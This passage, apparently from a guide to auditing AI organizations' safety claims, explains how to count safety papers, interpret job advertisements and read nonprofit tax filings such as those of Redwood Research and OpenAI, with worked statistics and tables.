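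The amount of text given to the sorter also matters. Finke gave the model only titles. A title is enough to classify "Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques" but not "Putting up Bumpers", a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. The model returned a probability for each title, and Finke rounded it to yes or no. After rounding, ten titles that each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety add nothing to the count, although about four of them should be included. Adding up the probabilities avoids this error if they are reasonably accurate.

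An auditor who uses a language model should record its exact name and version, the full instructions and the date. Strauss and colleagues name OpenAI's o3-mini as their classifier in one part of their paper and o4-mini in another, so anyone repeating the count would have to guess which model they used.

### Crediting a paper to an organization

Most papers on AI safety have several authors, often from several institutions, so an organization's total depends on how papers are credited. The conference count's compilers searched the text of the safety papers for names from a list of known organizations. Google DeepMind has 42 papers if each is credited only to the organization that led the work, and 107 if each is credited to every organization with an author on it.

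The ranking changes as well. Under the leading-organization rule, MATS comes first with 48 papers, and Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, has 46. Under the other rule, the companies move to the top, with DeepMind first, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Many of the additional papers come from company researchers who advised or worked with people elsewhere.

The compilers deliberately applied the leading-organization rule more leniently to nonprofits and universities. They credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or supervised, while one DeepMind author among university authors did not make DeepMind the leader. Fellowship programmes got credit even if they appeared only in the acknowledgments, which can also name a paper's funders. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations because they checked only the first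 page and the start of the acknowledgments.

Delaney and colleagues used a simpler test. They counted a paper if it was on a company's website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. The rule is reasonable because first authors usually do most of the work in machine learning, but it can credit a company for a paper that a student wrote during an internship, even if the research belongs to the student's long-running university project.

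The counting rule should fit the claim being audited. If a nonprofit says it will lead research on a topic, papers led by others are poor evidence. If it says it will support other groups, the auditor needs the papers its staff helped with, and the leading-organization rule would exclude most of them. Changing the rule halfway through an audit is a serious mistake. If an auditor counted DeepMind's papers by leadership one year and by any affiliation the next, DeepMind's output could appear to more than double even though its research stayed the same.

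### Weighting by authors or effort

A two-page post by one person and a paper by 40 people both add one to a simple count. Finke calls this the biggest fault of the analysis. One remedy is fractional credit, which divides each paper among its authors. Strauss and colleagues, for example, credit OpenAI with half a paper when two of a paper's four authors are from OpenAI.

A hypothetical organization contributed to three papers in one year. The first was a safety paper led by a university, with one of the organization's staff among its ten authors. The second was a safety paper written by four of the organization's staff. The third was a capabilities paper led by the organization, with 15 of its staff among the 20 authors.

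| Rule | Safety credit | Capabilities credit | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 2 papers | 1 paper | 67% |
| Leading organization | 1 paper | 1 paper | 50% |
| Fractional credit | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 papers | 0.75 papers | 59% |
| Number of its authors | 1 + 4 = 5 names | 15 names | 25% |

All four figures are correct. The last is probably closest to how the staff spent their time, since 15 people worked on the capabilities paper, but it is still rough because some authors work on a paper for a year and others contribute a dataset or a week of advice. Where a paper describes each author's contribution, the auditor can leave out the minor ones, but few papers give enough detail to estimate hours.

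Weighting can reduce the number of papers counted with little effect on shares. In the dataset of Strauss and colleagues, it reduced the count of academic safety papers from 795 to 438 and of corporate ones from 383 to 255. The safety shares hardly changed because weighting reduced the counts of other papers too. Without weights, safety makes up about 11.5 percent of the academic papers and 15 percent of the corporate ones. Strauss and colleagues report weighted shares of 12 and 16 percent.

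They counted an author with two affiliations under only one, and the 11 companies and universities in the sample took precedence. Under this rule, a charity would get no credit for the work of part-time staff who also hold a post at one of those universities.

### Why the four results don't line up

With the choices side by side, it becomes clear that the four counts answer separate questions.

| Count | Who or what sorted | Crediting rule | Safety publications | Compared with |
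|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Language model, from title and abstract | None for the overall share; leading organization or any affiliation for rankings | 2,328 | 55,794 accepted papers |
| Finke, 2016–2025 | Language model, from title | Whatever the company put on its site | A yearly share for each company | 378 posts and papers |
| Delaney and colleagues, 2022–2024 | People, with a language model as a check | Company website or first author | 80 | No comparison group |
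| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | Author from a listed institution, then fractional credit | 1,178 | 9,439 papers on generative AI |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 safety papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from 11 institutions. That is 12.5 percent, about three times the 4.2 percent at the conferences. The conference figure is a share of all accepted machine-learning papers, including work on subjects far from language models. Strauss and colleagues also used a broader definition, which raises their numerator. The two percentages therefore don't show whether the 11 institutions care more about safety than the rest of the field does.

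Delaney and colleagues did not count capabilities papers, so the 80 papers they counted can't show what share of the three companies' publications was about safety, or whether the companies put safety ahead of capabilities. The count does show that the companies published far more on human feedback than on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them.

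Anthropic's three totals are easy to confuse, but they measure different things and can't meaningfully be subtracted from one another. Finke counts 86 posts on all subjects. Strauss and colleagues count 62 papers, a weighted total that covers Anthropic's generative AI research, whether or not it concerns safety, and includes research posts. The conference count of 51 includes only safety papers that had at least one Anthropic author and appeared at one of three conferences.

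Even the labels inside a study need checking. The dataset table of Strauss and colleagues has one row for safety papers, with 383 from corporations, and another for "All Generative AI", with 2,157 from corporations. The table's four cells add up to exactly 9,439, the study's total number of papers, so the second row appears to exclude safety papers. The corporate safety share is therefore 383 out of 2,540 (383 + 2,157), or 15 percent. Treating 2,157 as the total would give almost 18 percent.

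A trend within one count is more reliable than a comparison between two, because the definition and the outlets stay the same. The rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent at the conferences is too large to be explained by disagreements over definitions. But it is weak evidence about alignment organizations, because most of the growth came from researchers outside them. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organization or funder on the compilers' list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve.

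### Measuring and correcting classifier errors

A classifier, human or machine, misses some safety papers and flags some papers that are not about safety. If these mistakes don't cancel out, the measured share of safety papers will be wrong however many papers the count includes. An auditor can correct for this by labeling a random sample by hand, without looking at the classifier's answers, and comparing the two sets of labels.

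The comparison yields two numbers, sensitivity, which is the fraction of safety papers that the classifier flags, and specificity, which is the fraction of other papers that it leaves unflagged. Suppose an auditor hand-labels 1,400 papers from the 2026 conferences and finds 100 about safety. If the classifier flags 90 of those, its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it also flags 26 of the other 1,300, it leaves 1,274 unflagged, so its specificity is 98 percent. These figures are invented and do not describe DeepSeek's actual performance.

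The classifier flagged 116 papers in the sample, or 8.3 percent, although only 7.1 percent were about safety. It missed ten safety papers but wrongly flagged 26 others. Its specificity was 98 percent, but so much of the sample was not about safety that a 2 percent error rate among those papers produced more false positives than there were missed papers.

To correct the whole count, start from how the observed share arises. It consists of the real safety papers that the classifier caught and the other papers that it flagged by mistake:

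Observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both error rates from a hand-labelled set and applies the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers, which is the same problem as sorting papers.

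For the 8.3 percent share in 2026, the calculation is (0.083 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.063 / 0.88, or about 7.2 percent. Of the 999 papers the classifier flagged, around 780 would be about safety and 220 would not, and it would have missed about 85 other safety papers.

Applying the same error rates to the 0.3 percent share in 2019 gives (0.003 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or about −1.9 percent, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate becomes negative when the observed share is below the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. At the assumed false positive rate of 2 percent, the classifier should have flagged about 54 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 even if none of them were about safety, but it flagged only nine. Its specificity in that year must therefore have been at least about 99.7 percent, rather than the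 assumed 98 percent.

Small shares need a far more specific classifier than large ones do. With sensitivity fixed at 90 percent, the corrected figures change as follows:

| Specificity | True share if 8.3% observed | True share if 0.3% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7.2% | −1.9% |
| 99% | 8.2% | −0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

At 99.9 percent, the corrected share for 2026 is higher than the observed one, because the papers the classifier missed now outnumber its false positives. An auditor can't assume that correction will always lower a safety share.

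Error rates estimated from a sample are uncertain too. With 1,300 non-safety papers in the sample, the real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.2 to 98.8 percent. That alone moves the corrected share for 2026 between roughly 6 and 8 percent, so reporting a single figure with a decimal place would overstate the precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to calculate an interval around the corrected share, and how to divide up the hand-labelling to narrow it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When the denominator is zero, the classifier flags safety papers and other papers equally often, so no formula can recover the share from its answers.

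Showing that specificity is very high takes a lot of reading. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an auditor who finds no false positives in a sample of 1,000 non-safety papers can be about 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.3 percent. For a year like 2019, that bound is as large as the share being measured. Reading the nine flagged papers and then searching the unflagged ones for likely misses is much quicker.

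A classifier's error rates for one year or organization may not apply to another. Few papers in 2019 were borderline cases of safety research, but many more were by 2026, so a classifier that made almost no mistakes on the earlier papers could make many more on the later ones. If an auditor wants to know whether a group's work changed after it adopted a new strategy, the hand-labelled sample should include papers from before and after the strategy changed. Otherwise a change in the classifier's mistakes can look like a change in the research.

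Hand labels can also be wrong, so two people should label the same papers separately and report how often they agree. Most nonprofits publish so few papers that the labelers can cover them all, which makes the formula unnecessary. With so few papers, chance becomes the larger problem. If a group published six interpretability papers out of ten one year and four out of ten the next, its priorities may not have changed, since two papers that slipped from December into January could account for the difference.

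## Reading job advertisements

Job advertisements appear sooner than papers, but they show only what a group plans to staff. A nonprofit that advertises a policy post may hire one person, hire three, or quietly withdraw the advertisement.

### Capturing and classing the advertisements

Advertisements tend to disappear once someone takes the job, so the auditor has to save the careers page regularly. Using fixed dates, such as the first working day of each month, keeps the auditor from picking a day that suits the argument. HR Dive, a trade publication, puts the average time from posting a job to an accepted offer at 63.5 days in 2025. If every advertisement stayed up for exactly that long, saving the page every three months would miss about three in ten, while saving it monthly would catch each one at least twice. In practice, some jobs close within days, and monthly captures can miss them.

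For earlier dates, the auditor can look for copies of the careers page in a public web archive. Careers pages often load their vacancies from a separate recruiting system, so the archived copy may be missing the job listings. Archived copies of the individual advertisements sometimes fill the gap. If no usable copy exists for a date, the auditor should record the data as missing rather than as zero openings, which would mean that the organization was advertising no jobs.

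Some recruiting systems make the work much easier. Greenhouse's *Job Board API* documents a feed from which anyone can download an employer's current advertisements, with their full text, departments and offices. Google DeepMind's careers page runs on this system. Each advertisement has its own number and a separate job number, so an auditor can count advertisements in London, New York and San Francisco that share a job number as one job in three locations. Individual records also give the dates of first publication and latest update, and any application deadline. General invitations to apply have no job number, so they are easy to set aside.

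If the advertisements have no job numbers, the auditor has to compare their texts. Two advertisements for a "Research Engineer" may share every paragraph about the company and differ only in the team they name, and merging them would leave one job out of the count.

The next step is to classify each job by its duties, because titles can mislead. Marketing Brew describes an advertisement from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, for a senior manager of "global public affairs and policy narratives". Its duties included preparing messages about security, open-source models and copyright. A search for "security" would find this job, although the work is public relations. Someone with the title "Software Engineer", on the other hand, may build tools for interpretability researchers full-time.

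A written codebook helps here as it does with papers. For AI companies, it should at least separate research on making models safe, enforcement of rules against misuse, protection of the company's own computers, and legal or policy work, because all four can be labeled "safety". Jobs that don't clearly fit need their own category, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

The auditor should also record when each advertisement opened and closed, because jobs that are hard to fill stay on a careers page longer. Suppose a company posts ten safety jobs and ten sales jobs every month. If the safety jobs take four months to fill and the sales jobs take one, the page will typically list 40 safety jobs and ten sales jobs. Safety would make up 80 percent of the openings but only half of the new advertisements. Reporting both figures helps readers avoid mistaking slow hiring for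 a greater emphasis on safety.

### Why shares need counts beside them

A hypothetical company has 200 openings one spring, 30 of them in safety. A year later it has 600, 60 of them in safety. The number of safety openings has doubled, but their share of all openings has fallen from 15 to 10 percent.

Whether this counts against the company depends on what it promised. If it said it would expand its safety team, the doubling of safety openings supports the claim. If it said safety would grow at least as fast as the rest of the company, the advertisements are evidence against the claim, because other openings more than tripled, from 170 to 540. The company would have needed 90 safety openings to keep their share at 15 percent.

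Safety's share of openings also depends on which jobs are counted. Suppose sales and administration accounted for 50 of the 200 openings in the first year and 300 of the 600 in the second. Among the remaining jobs, safety made up 30 of 150 and then 60 of 300, which is 20 percent both times. Safety's share of all openings still fell from 15 to 10 percent, entirely because sales and administration openings grew faster than the rest. A critic could reply that this growth is the problem. If the auditor publishes the counts for every category, readers can calculate the share either way.

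### What studies of AI companies' openings measured

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, examined open roles at leading AI companies in early March 2026. Over the previous year, go-to-market roles (sales and related work) had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

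Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. These rose from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Someone who sorted the openings by title could easily have put many of these jobs under engineering.

The study is good evidence that both companies were shifting their recruitment towards sales. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because Denain and Hutcheson report no separate safety category. A job testing models for dangerous behaviour might fall under research, engineering or something else. They also give no research share for the previous year, so readers can't tell whether research had become a smaller part of either company's recruitment.

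The percentages also don't show whether the companies were recruiting fewer people outside sales. At Anthropic, jobs outside sales fell from 83 to 69 percent of openings, but their number still rose if total openings grew by more than about 20 percent over the year. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on custom chips made up 3 percent of its listings, which implies roughly 700 openings in total and therefore about 50 in research.

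*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, gives a less formal count of job openings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Its writer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to read the companies' careers pages and sort the jobs, then questioned most of the findings. About 40 percent of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales, while 36 percent of DeepMind's were in research.

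This count's safety category is poorly suited to auditing alignment claims. It combines AI safety with security engineering and with trust and safety, the usual name for work against misuse of a product, but counts alignment and interpretability researchers under research. A company could therefore raise its "safety" figure by hiring people to protect its servers, while hiring ten alignment researchers would leave it unchanged. The writer partly corrects for this by breaking down the category, reporting that Anthropic had the most safety openings while OpenAI's were in traditional security.

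The sorting also has at least one visible fault. According to the post, only DeepMind had hardware openings, yet the writer predicts a consumer device from OpenAI because it was hiring camera and connectivity engineers. The post also reports that OpenAI had 12.5 times as many openings as Anthropic for engineers who work inside customers' businesses, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because the counts were 25 and two.

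An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, shows how far the choice of category can move a safety share. It is a weak source for the companies' plans, since it attaches confident guesses about motives to automatically sorted jobs. In May 2026 it listed 18 "Safety & Alignment" openings at Anthropic. It added 48 in trust and safety and 25 in legal and compliance, and presented the resulting 91 as 21 percent of the company's recruitment. That implies about 430 openings in all, so the same data give three shares:

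| What counts as safety | Openings at Anthropic | Share of all openings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment only | 18 | about 4% |
| Plus trust and safety | 66 | about 15% |
| Plus legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |

80,000 Hours runs a job board that lists jobs it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, written in early 2025, reports fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at DeepMind. It gives no counts for either company, so readers can't tell whether either change was large.

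A change in the job board's listing policy could also explain part of the OpenAI result. During 2024, 80,000 Hours lost confidence that OpenAI prioritized preventing catastrophe, and stopped listing its jobs unless they were directly in safety or information security. This would have reduced the number of OpenAI postings on the board even if OpenAI's own advertising hadn't changed.

The 80,000 Hours job board posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67 percent. The rise reflects both growth in the field and better searching, since 80,000 Hours says it became better at adding jobs over the years. It also warns that it surely misjudged some jobs and that, as a nonprofit, it may find other nonprofits' jobs more easily.

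The 80,000 Hours board also lists the number of open roles at each employer. One undated version shows 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at DeepMind and OpenAI. An auditor can use these listings to find advertisements to read, but can't use them to calculate the share of each company's openings that are in safety, because the board leaves out the companies' other jobs. Dividing 39 by a total from another website would combine counts made on different dates and with different definitions.

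### How often an advertisement leads to a hire

All of these studies count advertisements, and many advertisements never lead to a hire. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) matched US job postings to new positions that began within six months at the same company, in the same state, and with the same role and seniority. Hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. In later figures from the same firm, reported by NBC Los Angeles, hires fell from eight per ten postings in 2019 to four in 2024.

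Revelio Labs' ratio of hires to postings doesn't quite support its conclusion that fewer than one posting in two leads to a hire. If 25 out of 100 advertisements each led to two hires, the ratio would be 0.5 even though 75 advertisements led to none. The matching also misses people who start after six months or under a different title. A low ratio can also have innocent causes. For example, an employer that can't find anyone suitable may repost an advertisement, which adds a posting without adding a hire.

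A "ghost job" is an advertisement for a job that the employer does not currently intend to fill. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) estimates that up to 21 percent of advertisements may be ghost jobs, with more of them in specialized industries and larger firms. The estimate comes from about 269,000 interview reviews on Glassdoor. Ng used ChatGPT to label some of the reviews, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify them all. A review that describes a slow, vague interviewer could indicate a ghost job or just a bad interviewer, and Ng had no hiring records to check which. Fortune (2025) similarly reports that 18 to 22 percent of jobs listed through Greenhouse are fake.

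Other popular figures are less trustworthy. *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* (Shibu, 2025) reports a claim by a company that sells a résumé builder: nearly one in three US job postings never lead to a hire. The company appears to have compared the number of openings on one day with the number of hires in a month. An employer that posts ten jobs a month and fills every one after two months has 20 openings on any day but makes ten hires in any month. Subtracting its hires from its openings would wrongly suggest that half the openings were fake.

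Indeed Hiring Lab's *The internet has changed the way employers recruit* (2025) uses the same kind of official data more cautiously. In the three months to April 2025, US employers' monthly hires equalled 3.5 percent of employment, and the job opening rate was 4.4 percent. When hiring was at the same level in early 2014, the opening rate was only 3.0 percent. Because the method stayed the same, the change shows that there are now fewer hires per opening. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that cheap online advertising encourages employers to start more searches and to wait longer for an ideal candidate.

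None of these figures come from alignment organizations, so multiplying a group's number of advertisements by 0.5 would give false precision. A better method is to check the staff page for a matching new hire during the six months after each advertisement closes. This takes an afternoon for a nonprofit with 12 advertisements a year.

### Hiring that advertisements miss or exaggerate

An organization with no advertisements may still be hiring. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) uses a US government survey of about 16,000 workplaces a month from 2001 to 2006. Workplaces that reported no vacancies at the end of a month made 42 percent of all hires the following month. This is partly because employers opened and filled some jobs between survey dates, and an auditor's monthly captures would miss those too. The survey's definition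 of a vacancy also included jobs for which employers recruited only by word of mouth, so a careers page could easily show fewer vacancies than the survey.

Alignment groups also recruit without advertising. A research group may hire someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship there, in which case the only public trace is the advertisement for the fellowship. Senior people often come through personal contacts. 80,000 Hours says it frequently hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not often advertise such jobs. A count of advertisements can therefore make an organization's hiring look more junior and less focused on research than it is.

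An employer may keep a specialized job open all year to collect names in case someone leaves. Ng counts such a listing as a ghost job even if the employer would eventually like to hire. For example, a nonprofit's "research scientist" page that has been online since 2023 is not evidence of a plan adopted in 2026. The auditor can list advertisements open for more than six months separately and compare their old and new texts, since an edit that adds a new project is more informative than the page's continued existence.

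One advertisement can also cover many jobs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing for a research engineer might yield one hire, ten or none. The auditor should record when an advertisement mentions several positions, but many leave this out. If an organization replaces ten separate advertisements with one general one, its hiring can appear to have collapsed.

Some safety work is done by people with ordinary engineering titles. The newsletter post on 708 open roles describes machine-learning engineers on Anthropic's Safeguards team who build safety measures into its products. A reader who looked only at the job title would count them as product staff. The post also found only seven research openings at OpenAI, which had ten named research teams. The writer suggests that the teams might be full, that OpenAI might be hiring privately, or that it had moved on from research to selling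 products. The writer favours the last explanation because OpenAI had 31 openings in product engineering. But OpenAI could have had those openings even if its research teams were full or it was hiring researchers privately, so they are probably weak evidence for that explanation.

Even an organization's own job postings may not be comparable over time if it starts a new fellowship or changes its recruiting system, so the auditor should mark the date of any such change on charts.

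### When there are only five advertisements

Alignment nonprofits often have very few openings, so adding or removing one posting can noticeably change any percentage calculated from them. The 80,000 Hours employer list showed five openings at Redwood Research, 11 at Apollo Research and 17 at FAR.AI, compared with 39 at Anthropic.

Take an invented nonprofit with five openings, two of them in research. The research share is 40 percent. If the question is what the careers page contained that day, this figure is exact. But an auditor usually wants to know the organization's underlying tendency to recruit researchers, and five advertisements are a tiny sample of it. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

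Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of advertisements, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 5, the interval runs from about 12 to 77 percent, so the advertisements could come from an organization that rarely hires researchers or from one that hires mostly researchers. With 60 safety openings out of 600, the interval is roughly 8 to 13 percent.

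Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five advertisements as independent draws. A nonprofit that wins a grant for one project may post three related jobs in the same week. Combining two years of advertisements would give a larger sample, but if the organization's strategy changed during that time, the total would mix the old plan with the new one.

When an organization posts only a few job advertisements, their wording is usually better evidence than a count of each type. Suppose a nonprofit has said it will move from research to policy, and two of its five advertisements are for research roles. One is for a six-month contract to finish an existing paper, and the other asks for someone to answer technical questions from legislators. A third advertisement, for a policy director, offers a permanent post and a budget to hire four more people. The wording of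 these advertisements fits the announced move well, even though 40 percent of the roles are in research.

The useful details are the project the person will join, whether the post is new or a replacement, how long it lasts, who supervises it and whether the person will recruit others.

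## Reading tax filings and company accounts

Financial filings show what an organization spent money on, while job advertisements show what it hopes to do. The main filing for US nonprofits is Form 990, which has a 12-page core form in numbered parts and a set of lettered schedules. The summary on page 1 is easy to misread on its own. It is safer to start with the legal entity and period that the return covers, then read about programmes, expenses, pay, grants and related entities, and finally check that the net assets add up.

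Two nonprofits' tax returns for 2024 illustrate the method. One nonprofit is Redwood Research in Berkeley, California, which studies the risks of AI systems acting against human interests. The other controls OpenAI.

### Finding the latest return

The news organization ProPublica runs a free database, Nonprofit Explorer, with links to full returns. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives Redwood's main figures for 2021 to 2024. It also describes a shorter form, the 990-EZ, which nonprofits can file if they have less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. Redwood had only $22,060 in revenue in 2024, but it had to file the full form because it had $6.6 million in assets.

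The IRS also releases data files containing every line of electronically filed returns, and several websites republish them. Siviq shows the individual data fields of Redwood's 2024 return, and its totals match ProPublica's.

Other sites are less reliable. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* calls Redwood a private foundation, although Redwood's return identifies it as a public charity. LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists the nonprofit's 2024 expenses as $0 but also shows that it paid three people a total of about $710,000. Such sites are useful for finding a filing, but the auditor should take the figures from the filing itself.

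Alignment groups often use most of the six-month filing extension. OpenAI signed its 2023 return on 13 November 2024. It signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, the last permitted day, because the 15th was a Saturday. Databases then take time to add the returns. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group* lists Redwood's 2022 return as added on 19 January 2024, about two months after the extended deadline.

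For calendar year 2025, the extended filing deadline is 16 November 2026, so some returns may not reach the databases until early 2027. An organization may post its return on its own website sooner, but in August 2026 FAR.AI's site still listed no return later than 2024. The auditor should look for the 2025 return first and ask the organization for a copy if it isn't online. Anyone repeating the calculations for Redwood or OpenAI should add the 2025 figures once they are available.

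### Which body and which months

Page 1 opens with the filer's legal name, its employer identification number and the accounting period. The number identifies an organization more reliably than the name, because an organization normally keeps its number when it renames itself. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 names the filer as the OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI Inc. The new name dates from 28 October 2025, ten months after the accounting period ended, so OpenAI finalized the text in late 2025 even though the figures describe 2024. A change of wording in a return may therefore have been made after the year the return covers.

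A young organization's filings can omit most of its activity. FAR.AI left its fiscal sponsor and incorporated in October 2022, so its first Form 990 doesn't cover most of that year.

Suppose a similar group spends a steady $250,000 a month and incorporates on 1 October. Its first return shows $750,000 of expenses and its second shows $3 million. A reader comparing the two would conclude that spending had quadrupled, although it hadn't changed. The first year's other $2.25 million is in the sponsor's accounts, mixed with the money of every other project there.

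FAR.AI makes these records easy to find. Its page *We are committed to transparency* directs readers to the sponsor's filings and includes FAR.AI's own application for tax exemption, a form on which new organizations normally give projected budgets. If neither the sponsor nor the project publishes a separate total for the missing months, the auditor should mark the year as incomplete and start the comparison with the next year.

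A return can also include activities that the public doesn't associate with the organization. Redwood used to run Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups, and its returns included the costs. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reproduces the mission from the 2022 return, in which Redwood described both its alignment research and the co-working space. Constellation became a separate nonprofit in 2023, so an unadjusted comparison of Redwood's totals before and after that year would show a large fall that mostly reflects the split.

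### The mission and the programmes

In Part III of Form 990, the organization states its mission, then describes its three largest programmes and gives the expenses, grants and revenue of each. This part connects descriptions of the work to its cost more closely than any other part of the form.

Redwood reported a single programme for 2024, AI research, with expenses of $2,647,359, so the total doesn't show which research topic took priority. On page 1, Redwood describes its work as research on risks from powerful AI systems that act against human interests. But its mission line in Part III still describes research on interpretability and adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Cause IQ has the same Part III wording from an earlier return, so Redwood probably carried it forward without updating it. That makes it poor evidence of what staff did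 in 2024. Auditors can catch stale text by comparing each return with the previous one.

OpenAI also reported a single programme, with expenses of $7,672,066. Grants made up $7,610,333 of that, leaving $61,733 for everything else. Beside these figures, OpenAI lists achievements of the companies the nonprofit controls, including the video model Sora, free access to the o1-mini model, and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The nonprofit had one employee and total expenses of $7.8 million, so it can't have paid to develop those products.

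OpenAI states that these milestones came about through the nonprofit's control of the for-profit entities, so it doesn't hide the distinction. An auditor should still exclude any achievement whose cost isn't in the same return. Otherwise the audit will attribute a very large company's work to a small grantmaker's spending.

The mission line of the same return attracted far more attention than the programme. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and adds a goal of deploying safe AI responsibly and spreading the benefits widely. In the 2024 return, the whole mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Press reports that "safely" disappeared from the mission line are correct, but the 2024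 version also omits the clause about financial return and the goal of responsible deployment.

Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reads the change as a sign that OpenAI now prioritizes profit over safety. The rest of the return only partly supports that reading. OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in the programme description. It adds in the schedule for explanations that its subsidiaries' governing documents must put the charitable purpose ahead of maximizing profits.

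OpenAI's 2018 charter already defined the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Returning to eight-year-old wording is weaker evidence of changed priorities than writing a new mission statement would be. But OpenAI chose to drop the safety language from the line that people quote most, and an auditor should report that.

OpenAI signed the return with the old wording in November 2024 and the one with the new wording in November 2025, so it made the change between those dates, not necessarily in 2024. The two returns confirm only the latest of the six changes that Gioino counted. Checking the others requires a return for each earlier year.

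### Expenses by type and function

Part IX lists expenses by type, such as salaries or travel, and divides each one into three columns: programme services, management, and fundraising. The organization decides how to divide them, so costs can end up in the wrong column. Redwood's main expenses in 2024 were as follows:

| Type of expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | $679,955 |
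| Pay of officers and key employees | $606,075 |
| Other salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $236,099 |
| Office expenses | $569,932 |
| Outside contractors | $337,323 |
| Information technology | $269,966 |
| Everything else | $223,148 |
| Total | $2,922,498 |

About 91 percent of Redwood's total spending was in the programme column. That includes its grants, which all went to Constellation, the nonprofit that Redwood had spun off. Excluding the grants, Redwood spent $2,242,543, 88 percent of it on its programme.

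The form has no separate line for computing power, which may be why Redwood reported $570,000 in office expenses with only six employees. Part VII lists the highest-paid outside contractors, which for Redwood included the cloud companies DigitalOcean ($297,902) and Lambda ($175,201), as well as OpenAI ($150,018), which supplied access to its models. These payments total $623,121. That is more than Redwood reported on the line for outside contractors, so at least $286,000 must be on other lines, most likely office expenses and information technology.

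Redwood's spending on premises is similarly hard to find. Its return lists only $7,932 for occupancy, which usually includes rent, but $121,359 for membership dues. The dues may be fees for desks at Constellation, whose address Redwood shares, although the return doesn't name the recipient. Comparing one type of expense across several nonprofits is risky because another group might record the same costs as rent and computing equipment.

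### Pay

Part VII lists every director and officer, paid or not, along with key employees and up to five other staff who earned more than $100,000. Schedule J breaks down the pay of the higher-paid people, including bonuses and benefits.

In 2024 Redwood paid its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, $322,610 and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris (listed under his first name, Michael), $283,465, including benefits. ProPublica reports the total as "executive compensation", equal to 20.7 percent of expenses, although more than half of it went to Greenblatt, a researcher. Siviq calculates Greenblatt's pay as 1,462.4 percent of Redwood's revenue. The calculation is correct, but it shows only that Redwood raised very little that year.

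Readers can also use pay figures to estimate when people changed employer. In 2023 Redwood paid Nate Thomas, its co-founder and board chair, $183,333, which is eight months of a $275,000 salary. He received another $91,091 from a related organization, the same amount that LucidoData lists for him at Constellation. James Bregan, the finance chief, received seven months of a $250,000 salary from Redwood and the rest from Constellation. Constellation therefore probably took over its own payroll around August or September 2023. According to the job titles on the same list, four members of Redwood's technical staff left between June and November that year, which helps to explain Redwood's lower salary bill in 2024.

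The column for pay from related organizations is essential for OpenAI, because the nonprofit itself paid almost none of the people on its list. It paid $12,933 in total, all of it to its treasurer and secretary. Related organizations paid the people on the list $1,551,673, including fees of up to about $144,000 to outside directors and $65,638 to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Both columns together still omit some equity pay. According to Schedule J, three people on OpenAI's list took part in an equity scheme that gave them a share of a related company's future profits. For tax purposes, these interests had a liquidation value of $0 when the company granted them, so the pay table doesn't include their eventual value.

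### Grants, insiders and related bodies

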